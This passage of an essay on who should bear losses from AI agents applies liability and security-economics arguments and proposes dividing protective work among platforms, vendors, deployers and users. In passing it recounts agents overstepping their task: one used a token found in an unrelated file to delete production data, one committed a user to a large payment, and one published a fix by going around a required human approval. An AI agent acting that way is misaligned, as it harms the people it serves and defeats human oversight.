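A vendor also sees less than this argument suggests. Cursor's software could read the command `volumeDelete`, but the volume's identifier didn't show that the volume held production data, and the token was just a string of characters. Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep access wide, because an agent that can reach more can do more, which is what Context.ai was selling.

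In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would have courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent left its authorised task, rather than choose between blaming the user and blaming the developer. If the user directed each step, ordinary rules about defective tools apply. If the agent changed course without checking with anyone, Yao looks to strict product liability, comparing the agent to an employee who goes off on business of his own. An agent that was working in staging and then searched an unrelated file for a token seems closer to the second description, which would suggest that the vendor is liable. But a log can't show whether the platform could have prevented the incident with a more restricted token. Yao's method is therefore more useful for judging the agent's conduct than for deciding who should limit its access.

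### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the loss from an accident should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the person who could have prevented it at the least cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in a survey of liability rules that the aim is to minimise the total cost of accidents, including precautions, insurance and administration as well as the damage. If bargaining were free, everyone involved would agree beforehand that the person with the cheapest precaution should take it, and the others would pay that person if necessary. But 100,000 customers can't each negotiate with a hosting company about its tokens. A court should therefore put the loss on the cheapest avoider, who then has a reason to prevent the next accident.

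It doesn't matter under this rule who behaved worst, or whether the cheapest avoider was the injurer, the victim or a third party. Applied to the cases, it gives different answers:

- At Railway, the platform could add a delay once, while every customer would have had to arrange separate backups.
- In the first GitHub demonstration, the owner could have limited the token to one repository.
- At Amazon, the company could have corrected the role.
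- At Vercel, an administrator could have blocked unreviewed apps, or Context.ai could have revoked its tokens in March.

This counts against any general rule that platforms, or users, should always pay. The cheapest avoider depends on which precaution was missing.

The rule also has a limit. Schäfer and Schönenberger apply it to accidents that one person acting alone can prevent. PocketOS was a mixed case, because Railway could have made the deletion reversible but only PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent. When both sides should take some care, the aim is to minimise

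c(*x*) + c(*y*) + d(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the platform's care, *y* is the customer's, c is what each one's care costs and d is the expected damage. If the platform must pay for all the damage regardless of what the customer does, the customer's only cost is c(*y*), which is lowest when she takes no care. If the platform never pays, its only cost is c(*x*), and it has the same reason to do nothing.

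Schäfer and Schönenberger show that a compromise can work, in which the injurer pays but a careless victim gets less or nothing. This gives both sides a reason to be careful if courts set the right standard of care for the victim. For agents, a court would have to decide how carefully a small firm must store its tokens, which most judges would find difficult.

### When users are right to ignore advice

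Much official guidance asks customers to do more. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore such advice are often making a reasonable choice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, points out that everyone who follows security advice pays for it in time, while only the few who would otherwise become victims benefit. If advice lowers a person's yearly chance of some harm *H* by Δ*p*, it's worth following only if

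cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Even advice that stopped every attack would save the average user only 6 minutes a year (0.01 × 10 hours), or about one second a day. Herley made the same calculation for phishing, in which a fake website steals a password. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year and avoid an expected loss of about 2 minutes.

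The method also works for permission prompts. Imagine a programmer who answers 50 prompts a day, at five seconds each, on 230 working days. That takes

50 × 5 × 230 = 57,500 seconds,

or about 16 hours a year. If she catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and each one that gets through costs 100 hours of repairs, the prompts save her 13.6 hours for every dangerous command the agent attempts. They repay her time only if it attempts more than one a year. If she is working on a company's customer database, and losing it would cost 5,000 hours, one attempt in 40 years is enough. She could therefore reasonably turn the prompts off for a hobby project and keep them on at work.

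Herley's argument is weaker where the losses are larger or fall on other people. The users he discussed mostly had American bank accounts, and their banks refunded nearly all direct losses. PocketOS had no such protection. The Vercel employee, deciding whether to accept a consent screen, would have had no reason to consider the work Vercel's customers would face in replacing their passwords.

Herley says that most security advice has some benefit, and he does not conclude that people should ignore security. He says experts should ask for less and put the most important things first. For someone running a coding agent, one instruction to keep production tokens off the computer where it runs would probably be worth more than thousands of approval prompts.

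### Disputed cash withdrawals in America and Britain

Banks faced a similar question about responsibility when customers complained that cash machines had taken money from their accounts without their knowledge. In his 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Ross Anderson compared how two countries answered it.

In the United States, a court believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal, rather than the bank's experts, who said she must have made it. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. British banks denied that their systems could be at fault. They told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

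Some customers made false claims under the American rule, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson says the rule also encouraged banks to develop better security, including cameras. Herley adds that a customer who reported a loss within two days owed at most $50, even if she had written her PIN on the card.

In Britain, the banks' denials made it harder for them to find their faults. Bank employees could steal from accounts with little fear, because the bank would blame the customer. Such thefts usually showed up near the victim's home, which the banks took as proof that the victim had been careless. The banks kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't see patterns. In 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two transactions in three million. During a lawsuit the figure rose to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed one in 10,000. At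 that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one error.

Anderson was advising the customers in that lawsuit, and he had no figures to compare losses in the two countries directly. Still, his account gives a good reason to put some of the cost on suppliers, because a company that pays for failures has a reason to count them. Agent vendors and platforms have less reason to find out how often their products cause losses when their contracts leave those losses with the customer.

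The comparison with agents is limited because a bank ran the machine and held the records, whereas PocketOS, Cursor and Railway each saw part of what happened. A bank can also refund money, but nobody can restore a deleted database without a copy.

### Two hours each, or 40,000 hours of engineering

Suppose a platform has 100,000 customers who run agents with broad tokens. Each customer could spend two hours moving tokens out of the agent's reach and setting up backups, or the platform could spend 40,000 hours building narrow tokens and an undo feature. Assume for now that either option would prevent the same losses.

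| Assumptions | Hours if customers do the work | Hours if the platform does it | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100,000 × 2 = 200,000 | 40,000 | Platform |
| Only 15,000 customers run agents | 15,000 × 2 = 30,000 | 40,000 | Customers |
| Each customer needs only 15 minutes | 100,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 | 40,000 | Customers |
| Everyone spends 30 minutes changing tokens, and 20,000 customers spend 6 hours repairing scripts | 200,000 | 40,000 + 50,000 + 120,000 = 210,000 | Customers, narrowly |
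| Everyone spends 30 minutes changing tokens, but old scripts keep working | 200,000 | 40,000 + 50,000 = 90,000 | Platform |

If each customer spends two hours, the two options take the same total time at 20,000 customers. With 100,000 customers, they take the same total time if each customer spends 24 minutes. An hour of engineering may also cost more than an hour of a customer's time. If it costs five times as much, the two options cost the same when 100,000 customers spend two hours each.

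Building a feature takes roughly the same work for a thousand customers as for a million. The argument that platforms should bear the burden is therefore strongest for large ones, and a small hosting company might do better to start with a simple undo feature.

Doing nothing may also waste fewer hours than prevention would take. If 200 customers a year each lose 500 hours of work, they lose 100,000 hours in total. Asking all customers to spend two hours would take 200,000 hours, twice what it could save in the first year, which is Herley's objection again. The platform would recover its 40,000 hours within that year if its work prevented at least 40% of the losses. But if only 40 customers a year lose data, the losses total 20,000 hours, and the platform would need at least two years to recover its hours.

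No platform has published the figures needed to do this calculation for a real product. The calculation also assumes that both options prevent the same losses, which overstates the losses customers can prevent, because they can't build a narrower token themselves.

### Complexity, broken scripts and carelessness

In the example, broken scripts were enough to reverse the answer. A platform can avoid most of that breakage by letting existing tokens work as before and making new ones narrow by default. But the old tokens stay in people's files, where an agent can find them. The platform could expire them on a date announced well in advance, though somebody would still have to repair the scripts. An undo for deletions largely avoids the problem.

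More scopes also give users more to choose from. GitHub's form already lists about 50 permissions, and a hurried user who doesn't understand them may well choose the classic token instead. Jason Meller of 1Password would hold whoever authorised the access accountable, but he also told Help Net Security that "the secure thing has to become the easy thing". A platform could offer a few presets with plain names, such as "manage domains", and keep the full list for specialists. Presets can still be too broad, as GitHub's template slightly is. Complexity is a good reason to stop expecting users to pick scopes from a list, but software can pick from a long list quite well, as MiniScope's solver does.

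The third objection is that people who know they are protected take less care. The formula for shared care shows why this could happen, and some of the lawyers IMDA consulted worried that it would happen under strict liability. The American banks' experience suggests that the effect can be small. Compensation is also rarely complete. For example, a firm that gets its data back after two days has still gone without it for that time. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that a victim who expects less than full compensation still has some reason to be careful.

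An undo could make customers more relaxed about deletion, but they would probably still be better off because deletion would be much less harmful. Delaying deletion to allow an undo can also be a nuisance. A Hacker News commenter who had wanted data deleted at once under European privacy law complained about companies that only hide it and delete it later.

### Dividing the work by function

The three positions can be combined by giving each party the part of the work it is best placed to do.

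| Party | Its part of the work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Service platform | Offer narrow scopes and make destructive actions reversible | Knowing which scopes common tasks need |
| Agent vendor | Match each task to the narrowest scopes that cover it | Narrow scopes to choose from, and a clear request |
| Deployer | Set outer limits that no task may exceed | Knowing which agents its staff use |
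| User | State the purpose | A product that turns the purpose into limits |

IMDA gives a similar reason for dividing responsibilities. The developers of a model shape how it behaves but know little about how people will use it. Companies closer to the user know more about the task but have less power to change the agent's behaviour.

At PocketOS, this division would have provided several chances to prevent the loss. Railway would have offered a token that couldn't delete volumes, and Cursor would have refused to use a token from an unrelated file. If both had failed, the delay would have let Crane cancel the deletion. At Vercel, a limit on outside apps would have protected the company even though Context.ai requested more access than it should have. At Amazon, an outer limit on what Kiro could do in production would have been enough.

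In the first GitHub demonstration, the vendor's part was missing. A product that matched tasks to scopes would have obtained a token for only the repository in the request, instead of leaving the owner to do it by hand. For Claude Code's users, this division of the burden would replace most permission prompts with one statement of purpose, which they would still have to write clearly.

These cases are a fairly easy test of the division, since anyone proposing it today already knows what went wrong in them. Yao takes a harder case from *The New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to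 attend.

The agent needed to send messages to do what Heyneman had asked. No mail provider offers a permission that lets an agent arrange meetings but not promise money, and it's hard to see how one could. An undo feature wouldn't have helped much either, because the other side had already read the promise. Heyneman had stated his purpose, and as a private individual he had no company to set outer limits for him. That left only the vendor, whose software could have stopped to ask before committing him to a large payment.

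### What the division leaves uncovered

Heyneman's case shows that narrow scopes give little protection when the harm comes from using a permission the task needs. The same is true when an agent assigned to delete one supplier deletes the wrong one. Protection then depends on the vendor's checks or on the user's approval of the particular action.

People who work alone have no separate deployer. The freelance programmer with her own laptop would have to set her own outer limits, and she is unlikely to do so before something goes wrong. Her vendor could set default limits, for example by keeping the agent away from files that usually contain access tokens. This would make more work for the vendor and give it more power over what she can do with her own computer, so she would need a way to change the defaults.

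Old credentials are another weakness, because an agent that can search files may find them even if the vendor has matched its tokens to the task. About a quarter of the developers in 1Password's survey wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files, according to Help Net Security. Until somebody removes those credentials, an agent that finds them could use them to do things its own token doesn't allow.

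Outer limits can fail too if the agent can get around them. IMDA's working group heard of an agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way to publish the fix without him. The company's rule was sensible, but the system evidently didn't enforce it on every route to production.

The parties can also easily shift blame because they depend on each other. A vendor can say that it requested the narrowest scope the platform offered, and the platform can say that nobody asked for a narrower one. A user can state her purpose vaguely and then complain about the result. To tell which party had failed, someone would first have to set minimum requirements for each, such as a separate token for each kind of destructive operation or a fixed period for undoing actions.

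Even a clear division of the work doesn't settle who pays when everyone has done their part and the agent still causes harm. Some members of IMDA's group thought such a loss might be too unforeseeable to hold anyone responsible. Others replied that everybody now knows agents behave unpredictably, so a company that chooses to give an agent more autonomy may be accepting that risk.

The group's paper describes one arrangement in which a single party compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The victim would not have to prove which of several companies had failed. This would matter most to outsiders with no part in the division of work, such as the gym customer who lost her place on a waiting list. The paper doesn't recommend who should pay first.
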